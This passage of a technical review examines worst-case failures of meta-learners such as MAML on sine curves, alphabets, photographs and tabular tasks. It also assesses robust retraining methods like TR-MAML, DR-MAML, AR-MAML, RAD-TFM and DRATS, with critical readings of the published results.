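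Collins and colleagues' design can't separate the effects of rarity and scale, because its rare curves are also its largest. Reversing the proportions, to 95 slices of large amplitudes and five of small ones, would help. If MAML's error on the small curves were then high relative to the flat line's, rarity would be the more likely cause. Dividing each training loss by the flat line's loss would be a second check, because it would give every amplitude similar weight.

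In system identification, the outputs are scaled, so their size can't explain the tail of large errors on white-noise inputs. Some of the systems in that tail may be inherently hard, but we can't tell which from the published scores. The much larger errors on binary inputs suggest poor coverage, because only the input changed and the class of systems stayed the same. A search over filter settings alone would have missed this failure, so the task parameters should include the type of input signal.

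## Failures found in few-shot classification

A few-shot image problem, called an *episode*, has no amplitude or phase to vary. A 20-way 1-shot episode has 20 classes with one labelled image each, so random guessing is right 5% of the time.

The worst case is the lowest accuracy over the alphabets, class combinations or support images that the tester tries. Varying the support images has produced the lowest scores so far.

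### Alphabets

In 2020, Collins and colleagues meta-trained MAML on 25 Omniglot alphabets and tested it on those and on 20 new ones. They used 5,000 problems for each set, or at least 200 per alphabet, so chance affects the worst score much less than in their sine-curve test. MAML's accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Problem | Training alphabets, weighted | Training alphabets, equal | Worst training alphabet | New alphabets, mean | Worst new alphabet |
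|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 98.4 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 82.5 |
| 20-way 1-shot | 99.2 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 67.6 | 49.7 |
| 20-way 5-shot | 99.7 | 86.4 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 67.9 |

The weighted score weights each alphabet by how often it appeared in MAML's training. In the 20-way 1-shot test, this score is almost perfect, even though MAML gets two thirds of the answers wrong on one alphabet. It is even higher than the 5-way score, although telling 20 characters apart is harder than telling five apart.

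Both oddities arise because MAML drew alphabets in proportion to the number of class sets they contain. Suppose there are only three alphabets, with 50, 40 and 25 characters. Training runs for 60,000 iterations of eight problems, which makes 480,000 problems:

| Characters | Share of 5-way problems | Share of 20-way problems | Expected number of 20-way problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74.9% | 99.7% | 478,600 |
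| 40 | 23.3% | 0.3% | 1,400 |
| 25 | 1.9% | 0.0000001% | 0.0005 |

In 20-way training, the smallest alphabet has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of appearing at all. If the learner reaches accuracies of 99%, 90% and 35% on the three alphabets, the weighted mean is 99.0% and the equal mean is 74.7%. In 5-way training, the smallest alphabet supplies about 9,000 problems, which is probably why MAML's worst 5-way score is so much better. Training almost entirely on one or two large alphabets also makes their characters easier to memorise, which could explain why the weighted score rises with the number of classes.

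Rarity alone doesn't explain MAML's low score on its worst training alphabet. An alphabet that never comes up in training is effectively new, yet MAML scored 16 points lower on this alphabet than on any new one. The alphabet may be unusually hard, but it can be learned, since TR-MAML scored 82.4% on its own worst training alphabet after sampling them all equally often.

Wang and colleagues repeat the 99.2% in their 2023 paper as MAML's average on the training alphabets, and give a worst-half average of 80.9%. The word "average" doesn't show that small alphabets hardly count toward the 99.2%. When all alphabets count equally, the mean is only 76.5%. The worst half can't average more than the whole, so the 80.9% must use different weights or different problems.

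### Random groups of photographs

Wang and colleagues also tested MAML on mini-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They put 64 classes into eight random training groups and the other 36 into four test groups. All five classes in each 5-way 1-shot problem came from one group. MAML averaged 70.1% accuracy on the training groups and 48.0% on the worst of them. On the test groups it averaged 46.6%, with a worst score of 44.7%.

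The small gap on the test groups does not show that MAML handles all new classes about equally well. Random groups mix easy and hard classes, so their averages tend to be similar. The four groups of nine classes also contain only 504 of the 376,992 five-class combinations that the 36 classes allow, and the worst score is the lowest of just four averages.

The training groups had between six and ten classes. If MAML's training sampled groups in proportion to the number of possible class combinations in each, as it did with the alphabets, the smallest group supplied 0.9% of the training problems and the largest 38%. This imbalance could explain much of the 22-point gap on the training groups.

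### Hard combinations of classes

Choosing classes by meaning affects accuracy much more than grouping them at random. *Expert Training* (2020) reports 5-way 5-shot results for Meta-SGD, a version of MAML that also learns its step sizes. Meta-SGD's accuracy was 67.5% on random classes, 81.9% on semantically easy combinations and 58.6% on semantically hard ones. The 58.6% is an average over many hard problems, so accuracy on some combinations must be even lower.

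A random test would seldom include such problems. *Exploring intra-task relations to improve meta-learning algorithms* (2023) sorts 150 classes into 15 clusters and makes a hard problem by drawing all of its classes from one cluster. If every cluster has ten classes, only 3,780 of the 592 million five-class combinations are hard in this sense. A random test of 1,600 problems, as in the paper, would have a 99% chance of containing none of them.

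The paper therefore sets the proportion of hard problems directly and tests learners at several proportions. Once a learner has finished meta-training, its mean accuracy changes linearly with this proportion, so measurements at two proportions are enough to calculate the rest. For example, the Meta-SGD scores imply a mean accuracy of 63.0% on an equal mixture of random and hard problems.

Hard episodes can also change which learner looks best. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) compares learners on the easiest and hardest test episodes. The prototypical network, one of these learners, averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average. On mini-ImageNet, a larger network improved its mean accuracy but not its accuracy on hard episodes. On tieredImageNet, it was the best learner on easy episodes, but R2D2 did slightly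 better on hard ones. This slight lead could be luck because there were so few hard episodes, but the paper's advice to report accuracy on hard and easy episodes alongside the mean is sound.

### The worst of 500 random episodes

Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) argue in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* that testers should report the worst episode even when they draw episodes at random, because a user normally adapts a model once, to one support set, and can't average over hundreds of attempts. On 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet, the LR-DC method averaged 68.6% accuracy over 500 episodes but 37.3% on its worst episode. S2M2_R averaged 3.6 points less but did slightly better on its worst episode, at 37.6%.

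The argument for testing the worst case is stronger than the argument for using the single worst episode as the measure. The lowest of 500 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.04 standard deviations below the mean. Given LR-DC's mean and its standard deviation of 10.3 points, this predicts a worst episode of 37.3%, which is what Fu and colleagues found. For this method, the worst episode gives no information beyond the mean and standard deviation. It is more informative for Transductive-FT, where the same calculation predicts 32% but the worst episode scored 24%.

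The lowest of 500 scores is also noisy. With a standard deviation of ten points, it varies by almost four points from one sample of 500 to the next, so S2M2_R's lead of a quarter of a point is too small to show a real difference. Each episode has only 75 query images, and at LR-DC's accuracy, chance in drawing them, rather than the learner or the support set, could account for about a quarter of the variance between episodes.

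Fu and colleagues say that the worst-case measures rank methods almost consistently, but MixtFSL is one exception. In the 5-shot test, it had the second-lowest accuracy of the eight existing methods on its worst episode, but the fourth-highest average over its worst ten. The average of the worst ten is the better figure to report, since one unlucky episode affects it much less.

### Choosing the support images

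Random episodes mix the effects of classes, support images and query images. Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, kept the classes and query images fixed and searched for the support images that gave the lowest accuracy:

1. Start with a random support image for each of the five classes.
2. For the first class, try all 400 candidate images and keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the query set.
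3. Do the same for each of the other classes, keeping the images already chosen.
4. Go through the classes twice more.

In 1-shot problems, the search takes about 6,000 evaluations, although there are about ten trillion possible support sets. In one problem, choosing the worst snail image lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and then choosing the worst red pepper image lowered it to 37%. After one pass through all five classes, accuracy was 2.9%.

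The search worked on every learner tested. One of them, MetaOptNet-SVM, adapts by fitting a linear classifier to a network's features. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, on CIFAR-FS, another collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Learner | Support images per class | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | 5.9 | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| MAML | 10 | 26.3 | 70.9 | 85.8 |
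| Prototypical network | 1 | 5.1 | 63.8 | 84.9 |
| Prototypical network | 10 | 27.3 | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 1 | 5.3 | 70.8 | 87.7 |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 10 | 22.2 | 87.1 | 93.6 |

Guessing would score 20%, so with one bad image per class these learners do far worse than if they had ignored the support set. Even with ten images per class, their worst-case accuracy is only slightly above 20%.

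Agarwal and colleagues scored the chosen support sets on the same query images that guided the search, which makes the lowest accuracies somewhat too low. The effect should be small, because each problem has 1,000 query images. If 6,000 classifiers guessed at random, the lowest score would still be about 15%. Testing the chosen support sets on new query images would have shown how large the effect is.

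Searching finds far worse cases than random sampling does. On 1-shot mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks had similar mean accuracies in the two papers, 54.2% for Fu and colleagues and 53.4% for Agarwal and colleagues. Accuracy was 19.8% on the worst of 500 random episodes, while the searches lowered it to 4.7% on average without changing the classes. The underlying networks may differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

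#### Ordinary images that mislead

The researchers did not alter any image, and most of the harmful ones look like normal examples of their class. In the case they show, only a greyscale picture labelled "plain" (the landscape) and a mobile phone labelled "telephone" seemed questionable. In one problem, 3,335 of the 3,991 different support sets tried during the search gave less than 50% accuracy. That is not the rate in random draws, because the search was designed to find bad sets.

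This can happen even when the classes are well separated. As a simplified example, suppose a network turns each image into a single number, which averages −3 for cats and 3 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A boundary at zero then classifies 99.9% of images correctly. But a 1-shot learner has only one cat and one dog, so it puts the boundary halfway between them. If its cat happens to have a higher number than its dog, it will misclassify almost every image. This happens with only about one random pair in 90,000, but 400 candidates per class give 160,000 pairs, so a search has a fair chance of finding one.

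On one new problem, a linear classifier trained on all 400 images per class reached 94.3% accuracy, but accuracy was only 2.9% with the worst choice of a single image per class. The features could separate the classes, so the failure came from having to place the boundaries using one image per class.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that such failures become exponentially rare once classes are far enough apart. Their theorem requires a distance proportional to the number of features, which was 2,560 in their network. However, the proof treats a squared distance as a plain distance. With that corrected, the distance only needs to grow with the square root of the number of features.

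#### Training on the worst support sets

They then ran the same search during meta-training, so that the learner always adapted to bad support images. For MetaOptNet-SVM on CIFAR-FS, worst-case accuracy on the training classes rose from 9.7% to 93.5%, but on new classes it was 5.0%, compared with 5.3% after ordinary training. R2D2's rose from 13.8% to 46.3% on training classes but only from 6.1% to 6.8% on new ones.

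Plots of the features suggest why. After this training, images of the same training class lay close together and far from other classes, so almost any image could represent its class. Images of new classes remained more spread out. Measuring robustness only on the training classes would have made the problem look solved.

### Pretrained vision models

These learners were trained on small image collections, so poor features may explain their failures. In *HARD-META-DATASET++*, Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023) tested much stronger vision models that had been trained on large image collections. The search by Agarwal and colleagues took 20 to 200 minutes per problem, which would have been too slow for these tests.

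The faster method gives every candidate image a weight and represents each class by the weighted average of its images' features. It takes one gradient step on the weights to increase the query loss, then keeps the images with the highest weights. This is at least 20 times as fast and finds problems of similar difficulty. The method does not search over classes, so the benchmark built with it tests hard support sets but not hard class combinations. The benchmark contains 2,400 problems, most from Meta-Dataset, a standard benchmark of ten image collections.

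Pretraining did not remove the failures. On the hard Meta-Dataset problems, accuracy fell by at least 20–25% compared with random problems, for every model and both ways of adapting. For one large vision transformer, the drop was about 20% when it classified by the nearest class average and about 30% when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the support set. Fine-tuning had the larger drop even though the researchers had chosen the problems to be hard for the nearest-average method.

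CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, ranked sixth on ordinary Meta-Dataset problems but first on the hard ones when fine-tuned. Basu and colleagues suggest that this kind of pretraining may make models more robust. However, they found the hard problems by searching for support sets on which a different model, a small vision transformer trained on images alone, did poorly. CLIP may do poorly on other support sets that this search missed.

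The benchmark gives a clearer idea of what makes a support set bad. When query images from one collection with labelled viewpoints showed objects from the front or back, the hard support sets contained mostly side views, while the easy ones contained more front and back views. In videos that blind people recorded on their phones, hard support sets differed more from the query images in features such as blur and framing. To check this without a search, Basu and colleagues built problems with mismatched support and query images, and accuracy was again lower on average.

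Users can avoid this kind of failure more easily than one caused by a hard combination of classes. Someone teaching a model to recognise a mug can photograph it from several sides, but can't make two similar mugs look different.

The models in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The same kind of search could test a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt, since those examples serve as its support set. Agarwal and colleagues expected their findings to apply to language and speech but did not test this. A tester could swap the examples one at a time, as Agarwal's team did with images, and then score the worst prompt on questions the search had not used.

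## Retraining on hard tasks and what it costs

The obvious remedy for a learner that fails on certain tasks is to train it on more tasks of that kind. TR-MAML, DR-MAML and AR-MAML do this during meta-training. They keep MAML's inner gradient step and change only which tasks the outer update uses and how heavily it weights them. The same changes to a CNP give TR-CNP, DR-CNP and AR-CNP.

### TR-MAML: weights that follow the losses

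Collins and colleagues start from a fixed list of n training tasks and keep a probability pᵢ for each:

1. Set every pᵢ to 1/n.
2. Draw C tasks from the list, all equally likely, and one problem from each.
3. Adapt to each support set and measure the query loss Lᵢ.
4. Move the starting weights downhill: w ← w − η_w (n/C) Σ pᵢ ∇Lᵢ.
5. Raise the probability of each task drawn: pᵢ ← pᵢ + η_p (n/C) Lᵢ. Then replace p with the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 1.
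6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are three tasks with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, all three are in every batch, and η_p is 0.3. After one round, their probabilities are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46. If the losses stayed the same, the probabilities would be 0, 0.20 and 0.80 after four rounds, and eventually the hardest task would have all the probability. In real training, the hardest task's loss should fall as its probability grows, until another task has the highest loss.

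TR-MAML comes with a guarantee for new tasks that are mixtures of the training tasks. If a new task draws its problems from training task i with probability aᵢ, then:

loss on the new task = Σ aᵢ × (loss on task i) ≤ the highest loss on any training task

This inequality holds for any learner, and TR-MAML makes the right-hand side as small as possible. In the 20-way 1-shot alphabet test, for example, TR-MAML gets at least 82.4% right on any mixture of the training alphabets, apart from sampling error, while the same argument gives a lower bound of only 33.9% for MAML. The full theorem adds an allowance for the limited number of problems seen from each task. With 100 tasks, 10,000 problems from each and losses of at most 1, one part of this allowance is about 0.02 at 95% confidence. The other part depends on how flexible the network is and could be much larger.

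The guarantee covers only mixtures of the training tasks, and a mixture of small and large sine curves contains no medium ones. It therefore doesn't cover a curve of amplitude 3 when training used only amplitudes below 1.05 and above 4.95. The uncovered amplitudes make up 390 of the 490 slices on which Collins and colleagues tested TR-MAML. The guarantee also excludes every new alphabet, since no mixture of known alphabets contains a new character. Any improvement on those tasks is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't predict.

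### DR-MAML: the hardest part of each batch

In 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced the worst task with the tail average. Each update of DR-MAML has two stages:

1. Adapt to every task in a batch, record the query losses, and estimate their α-quantile (the VaR).
2. Update the starting weights using only the tasks at or above that quantile.

With α = 0.7 and a batch of ten tasks, the update uses the three hardest. If their losses are 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0, all three are still weighted equally, so a single extreme task can't dominate the update as it can in TR-MAML.

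The learner also has to adapt to the tasks it then discards. To update on as many tasks as MAML does, it must adapt to twice as many at α = 0.5 and 3.3 times as many at α = 0.7. When Lv and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, it improved average and tail accuracy on 150 new problems but needed more memory and training time.

Wang and colleagues prove that the two stages reach at least a local optimum if the error in the quantile never exceeds λ/(β(1 − α)²), where λ is the learning rate and β is the highest density of the losses. This condition is very strict. At α = 0.7, a quantile estimated from B tasks has a standard error of at least about 0.46/(β√B), so with a learning rate of 0.001, a batch would need about 1,700 tasks for even the typical error to be small enough. Practical batches are far smaller, so the case for DR-MAML depends on its scores.

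A better quantile estimate seems to help a little. DR-MAML+, from Lv and colleagues, smooths the distribution of losses before estimating the quantile. On new mini-ImageNet classes, it raised mean accuracy from 49.4% to 49.9% and mean accuracy on the worst half of tasks from 47.5% to 48.1%.

### AR-MAML: a learner and an adversary in turn

AR-MAML, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains on tasks from a normalising flow that changes along with the learner:

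1. Draw a batch of tasks from the flow.
2. Adapt to each support set, then update the starting weights on the mean query loss of the whole batch.
3. After a fixed number of such updates, adjust the flow so that tasks with above-average losses become more common, subject to the penalty λ on moving away from the base distribution.
4. Repeat from step 1.

AR-MAML can generate as many hard tasks as training requires, but only for families with continuous task parameters. DR-MAML, by contrast, relies on hard tasks appearing in random batches.

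Without the penalty (λ = 0), the flow collapsed and AR-MAML failed badly on ordinary sine curves. This was probably because almost every training task then came from one narrow band of the range, and nothing stopped the learner from getting worse elsewhere. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2, performance on ordinary sine curves suffered much less.

### Results on sine curves

These are the mean squared errors on the 490 amplitude slices, after training on mostly small curves. "Group DRO" is a variant of DR-MAML that keeps every task in the batch but gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with its loss.

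| Learner | 5-shot mean | 5-shot worst slice | 5-shot worst 30% | 10-shot mean | 10-shot worst slice | 10-shot worst 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.02 | 3.89 | – | 0.66 | 2.57 | – |
| TR-MAML | 1.09 | 2.82 | 1.79 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| DR-MAML | 0.89 | 2.91 | 1.76 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 0.96 |
| DR-MAML with Group DRO | 0.91 | 3.57 | 1.83 | 0.61 | 1.90 | 1.13 |

Wang and colleagues give TR-MAML's worst 5-shot error as 2.28, but both the earlier version and the NeurIPS version of Collins and colleagues' paper give 2.82 ± 0.35. The 2.28 appears to be a misprint with two digits swapped. It makes TR-MAML look clearly better than DR-MAML in the worst case. With the correct figure, the difference is 0.09, well within the uncertainty of either score.

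The error on the worst slice is a noisy measure, and the confidence intervals of MAML and TR-MAML overlap slightly on it. The standard deviation of errors across all 490 slices is better evidence. It fell from 0.88 with MAML to 0.43 with TR-MAML, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

DR-MAML improved the mean as well as the worst slice. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test distributions, which makes sense. Large curves made up only 5% of the training tasks. If they are always among the hardest 30% of a batch, they make up 17% of the tasks used for updates, which brings training closer to the test distribution, where most curves have amplitudes above 1.05.

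Wang and colleagues also varied α. As it rose, DR-MAML's mean and tail errors approached TR-MAML's. Up to α = 0.8, the choice of α made little difference, and DR-MAML mostly had a lower mean error than either of the other two methods. At some values of α it had a higher tail average than TR-MAML, although it is trained to minimise that average.

The effect of batch size was less clear. On sine curves, the mean error fell as batches grew and then rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to better quantile estimates and the rise to less efficient training with very large batches. On photographs, there was no clear trend, perhaps because all the batches were small.

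The two-stage method's advantage over Group DRO also depended on the kind of task. It was consistent on sine curves, though the 5-shot means differed by only 0.02. On new photograph classes, the method's mean accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 49.1% for Group DRO. Wang and colleagues suggest that estimates of both the quantile and the exponential weights may be heavily biased in image classification, whereas the quantile is easier to estimate in continuous families such as sine curves.

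#### With no gap in the training range

The 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues drew training and test curves from the same uniform distribution. That removes the mismatch that favoured DR-MAML, and it also covers CNPs:

| Training method | MAML, mean | MAML, worst half | CNP, mean | CNP, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| TR | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.048 | 0.076 |
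| DR | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Group DRO | 0.481 | 0.816 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| AR | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.019 | 0.033 |

TR-CNP's mean error was twice the CNP's, and its error on the worst half of tasks was nearly twice as high. One explanation is that training on only the worst task in each batch wastes data. Wang and colleagues describe TR-MAML as training this way, but Collins and colleagues' algorithm does not. If Wang and colleagues implemented it as they describe, TR-CNP learned from one task at a time, and often from one that was hard only because its support points were badly placed. The result would then be weak evidence about the original method, which needs a fixed list of tasks.

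On the adversarial distribution, AR-MAML's mean error was 0.405 and DR-MAML's was 0.499. That comparison is biased toward AR-MAML because its own adversary produced the test tasks. AR-MAML's lead is much smaller on the scores in the table, which are a fairer comparison (0.782 against 0.793 on the worst half, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03).

Results on the simulated machines were similar. On uniformly drawn acrobots, AR-MAML had 10% less mean error than MAML and 11% less on the worst half. On pendulums drawn from a normal distribution, DR-MAML did slightly better than AR-MAML on both measures. Lv and colleagues report that when a simple simulated robot had to reach a goal, DR-MAML improved the mean reward from −21.1 to −19.6. It improved the average over the worst half, the hard tasks it was meant for, only from −29.2 to −28.9.

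### Results on alphabets and photographs

On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, whether retraining lowered the average depends on whether alphabets count equally or by their share of MAML's training. Collins and colleagues report it both ways (accuracies in per cent):

| Learner | Training alphabets, weighted | Training alphabets, equal | Worst training alphabet | New alphabets, mean | Worst new alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
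| MAML | 99.2 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 67.6 | 49.7 |
| TR-MAML | 92.2 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| DR-MAML | 99.6 | – | 57.9 | 74.6 | 51.0 |

TR-MAML scored 7 points lower than MAML on the weighted average and 13.5 points higher on the equal-weight average. MAML is the better choice for a user who expects mostly tasks from the large training alphabets, and TR-MAML is probably better for anyone else.

But this gain may not come from TR-MAML's changing probabilities. TR-MAML drew all alphabets equally often, whereas MAML almost never drew the small ones. MAML with equal sampling might do about as well, but Collins and colleagues don't report that test. The results fit this explanation. In 5-way problems, where MAML's sampling was much less lopsided, TR-MAML's mean on new alphabets was 0.4 points lower than MAML's. In 20-way problems, it was 6.7 points higher with one example per character and 7.6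 points higher with five. The sine-curve experiment is a cleaner test of the method because both learners sampled all slices equally.

Sampling could also explain why DR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst training alphabet only to 57.9%. If it sampled alphabets the way MAML did, small alphabets hardly ever appeared in a batch, so DR-MAML could hardly ever select them when it picked the hardest half of the batch.

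On mini-ImageNet, TR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst training group from 48.0% to 60.7% but lowered the mean from 70.1% to 63.2%. DR-MAML did better on both, reaching 63.4% on the worst group and a mean of 70.2%. On new classes the differences were small, with means of 46.6% for MAML, 48.5% for TR-MAML and 49.4% for DR-MAML. As with training on bad support images, most of the benefit was on classes seen in training.

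### Retraining tabular models

Peroni and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale with RAD-TFM, which starts from an already trained prior-fitted network. In each round, it searches for generator settings with large optimality gaps, then trains the network on 1,000 to 3,000 synthetic tables, mostly from settings where the gap is large and the tables resemble real ones from the chosen field. After 5 to 30 rounds, the network has seen at most 90,000 new tables, less than 0.1% of the number used to train TabPFN V2 originally.

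Peroni and colleagues compared the result with the original TabPFN V2, a version fine-tuned on real data, and five conventional methods at their default settings. The strongest of those was CatBoost. The scores are normalised AUC, which gives the worst method on each dataset 0 and the best 1:

| Benchmark (datasets) | CatBoost | TabPFN V2 | Fine-tuned | RAD-TFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPertNet (70) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.849 |
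| TabArena (21) | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.922 | 0.942 |
| PMLB (91) | 0.780 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Engineering (20) | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.931 |
| Genomics (11) | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| Healthcare (31) | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.897 |

The largest gain is a 10.8-point lead over CatBoost on TabPertNet. Normalising makes such gains look bigger than they are. If three methods have raw AUCs of 0.900, 0.905 and 0.910, their normalised scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a raw gap of half a point becomes a normalised gap of fifty points. TabPFN's raw AUC rose from 0.802 to 0.819 on TabPertNet and from 0.878 to 0.885 over all six benchmarks. RAD-TFM beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin on TabPertNet, TabArena and Engineering, but not on the other three benchmarks.

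How much of this comes from the hard tasks? Peroni and colleagues trained two partial versions, one with realistic tables but no adversary and one with the adversary but no constraint to be realistic. These are the raw AUCs over all the datasets:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original TabPFN V2 | 0.8780 |
| Realistic tables only | 0.8819 |
| Adversary only | 0.8818 |
| Both | 0.8851 |

The gains are nearly additive, which suggests that the two parts fix different problems. Adding the adversary to realistic tables produced a gain of 0.0032. On PMLB, it had no effect or a slightly negative one (0.9121 without it and 0.9119 with it).

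In a test on TabArena with equal numbers of training tables and updates, RAD-TFM gained 0.0040 in raw AUC, while fine-tuning on real data lost 0.0844. The comparison is not entirely fair to fine-tuning, because the RAD-TFM figure comes from a selected checkpoint and the fine-tuning figure from the end of a run that had shown small gains early on. Choosing the best checkpoint for each would be fairer. The test does show that long fine-tuning on a limited collection of real tables can severely reduce performance, and that training on new synthetic tables avoided this loss.

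The same procedure worked on TabICL V2, a prior-fitted network with a different architecture. Its normalised AUC rose significantly, from 0.837 to 0.868. Fine-tuning reached 0.850, which was not significantly different from 0.868.

RAD-TFM raised the average on every benchmark but made results worse on some datasets. The original TabPFN was the outright best of the three versions on 11 of the 70 TabPertNet datasets and 15 of the 91 in PMLB, while the new version was best on 37 in each. The new version's scores also varied less from dataset to dataset, with the standard deviation on TabPertNet falling from 0.345 to 0.215. Peroni and colleagues don't report the worst datasets separately, so there is stronger evidence that RAD-TFM improves averages than that it improves worst cases.

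### Giving hard tasks more practice

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) also tests the idea, training one agent on up to 50 simulated robot tasks. A label tells the agent which task it faces, so unlike a meta-learner, it doesn't have to adapt from examples.

The DRATS method measures how far the agent's reward on each task falls short of a reference, usually the best reward seen so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then draws tasks with probabilities proportional to exp(η × shortfall). If η = 2, three tasks with shortfalls of 0, 0.2 and 0.8 get 13%, 20% and 67% of the practice. Solved tasks therefore stay in training, and a minimum probability keeps their share from falling too low.

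DRATS had the highest average reward on all three robot benchmarks, and the gains came mostly from the hardest tasks. On a set of six simulated bodies, it was the only method that learned to control both the ant and the humanoid. On a set of 50 tasks, it practiced hard tasks, such as disassembling an object, two to three times as much as the other methods did.

One of those other methods shifts training away from a task once it counts as solved. Performance on such tasks repeatedly collapsed, and the agent had to learn them again. AR-MAML failed in much the same way at λ = 0, and both problems were fixed by continuing to train partly on tasks the learner could already do.

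Corrado and colleagues also compared two ways of emphasizing hard tasks. One draws hard tasks more often, and the other draws all tasks equally but gives the hard ones larger weights, as TR-MAML does. Training needed less data with the first method. A larger weight multiplies the noise in a task's gradient along with the signal, whereas drawing the task more often reduces the noise.

The worst shortfall, averaged over training, provably comes within ε of the best possible after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes a learner that does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, which cannot be guaranteed for a deep network. It also requires a finite list of tasks, so it would not cover sine curves whose amplitudes vary continuously.

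### When the average falls and when it rises

A learner that must serve many tasks with one set of starting weights has to compromise. The two-weight learner shows how much this can cost. With phases from 0 to π, its best starting point for the mean is −1.62 cos x. Its best starting point for the worst curve is about −0.21 cos x. Averaged over random support sets, the losses are:

| Starting point | Mean loss | Worst loss |
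|---|---|---|
| −1.62 cos x (best mean) | 0.86 | 3.98 |
| −0.92 cos x (halfway) | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| −0.21 cos x (best worst case) | 1.17 | 3.58 |

Moving all the way from the minimum of the mean loss to the minimum of the worst-case loss raises the mean by 36% and cuts the worst case by 10%. Moving halfway gives about 70% of that improvement with a quarter of the increase in the mean. The mean changes little near its minimum, so the first steps away raise it much less than later ones. This may partly explain why DR-MAML with a moderate α usually gives a better compromise than TR-MAML.

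Retraining can do much more harm if some tasks are impossible. Suppose one task has an unavoidable loss of 2.0, and another has a loss of 1.0 that training could reduce to 0.2. The worst loss is 2.0 whatever the learner does, so TR-MAML would eventually put all its weight on the task where there is nothing to learn. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently unusual tasks can lower average performance. They suggest leaving out a known share of bad tasks but did not test this. Training on the optimality gap, as RAD-TFM does, is a more general solution if the baselines are good enough to show which losses are avoidable.

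Average performance can rise if the test contains more hard tasks than ordinary training did. This happened with DR-MAML on the 490 slices and probably with TR-MAML on the new alphabets. In these cases the gain comes from correcting a poor training distribution, and someone who knew the right proportions in advance could get the same gain by sampling tasks in those proportions.

More surprisingly, DR-MAML and AR-MAML improved average performance on the training distribution itself when sine curves were drawn uniformly. Ordinary MAML trains to minimise the mean loss on that distribution, so it must have stopped before reaching the minimum. Hard tasks have more loss left to remove, so concentrating on them may have been a faster way to train. If so, the advantage should shrink as ordinary training continues, as it did on the white-noise test in system identification, where ordinary training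 overtook robust training once both had generated the same number of systems. Few comparisons of MAML with its robust versions control for the number of tasks generated, although DR-MAML at α = 0.7 adapts to more than three tasks for every one it uses.
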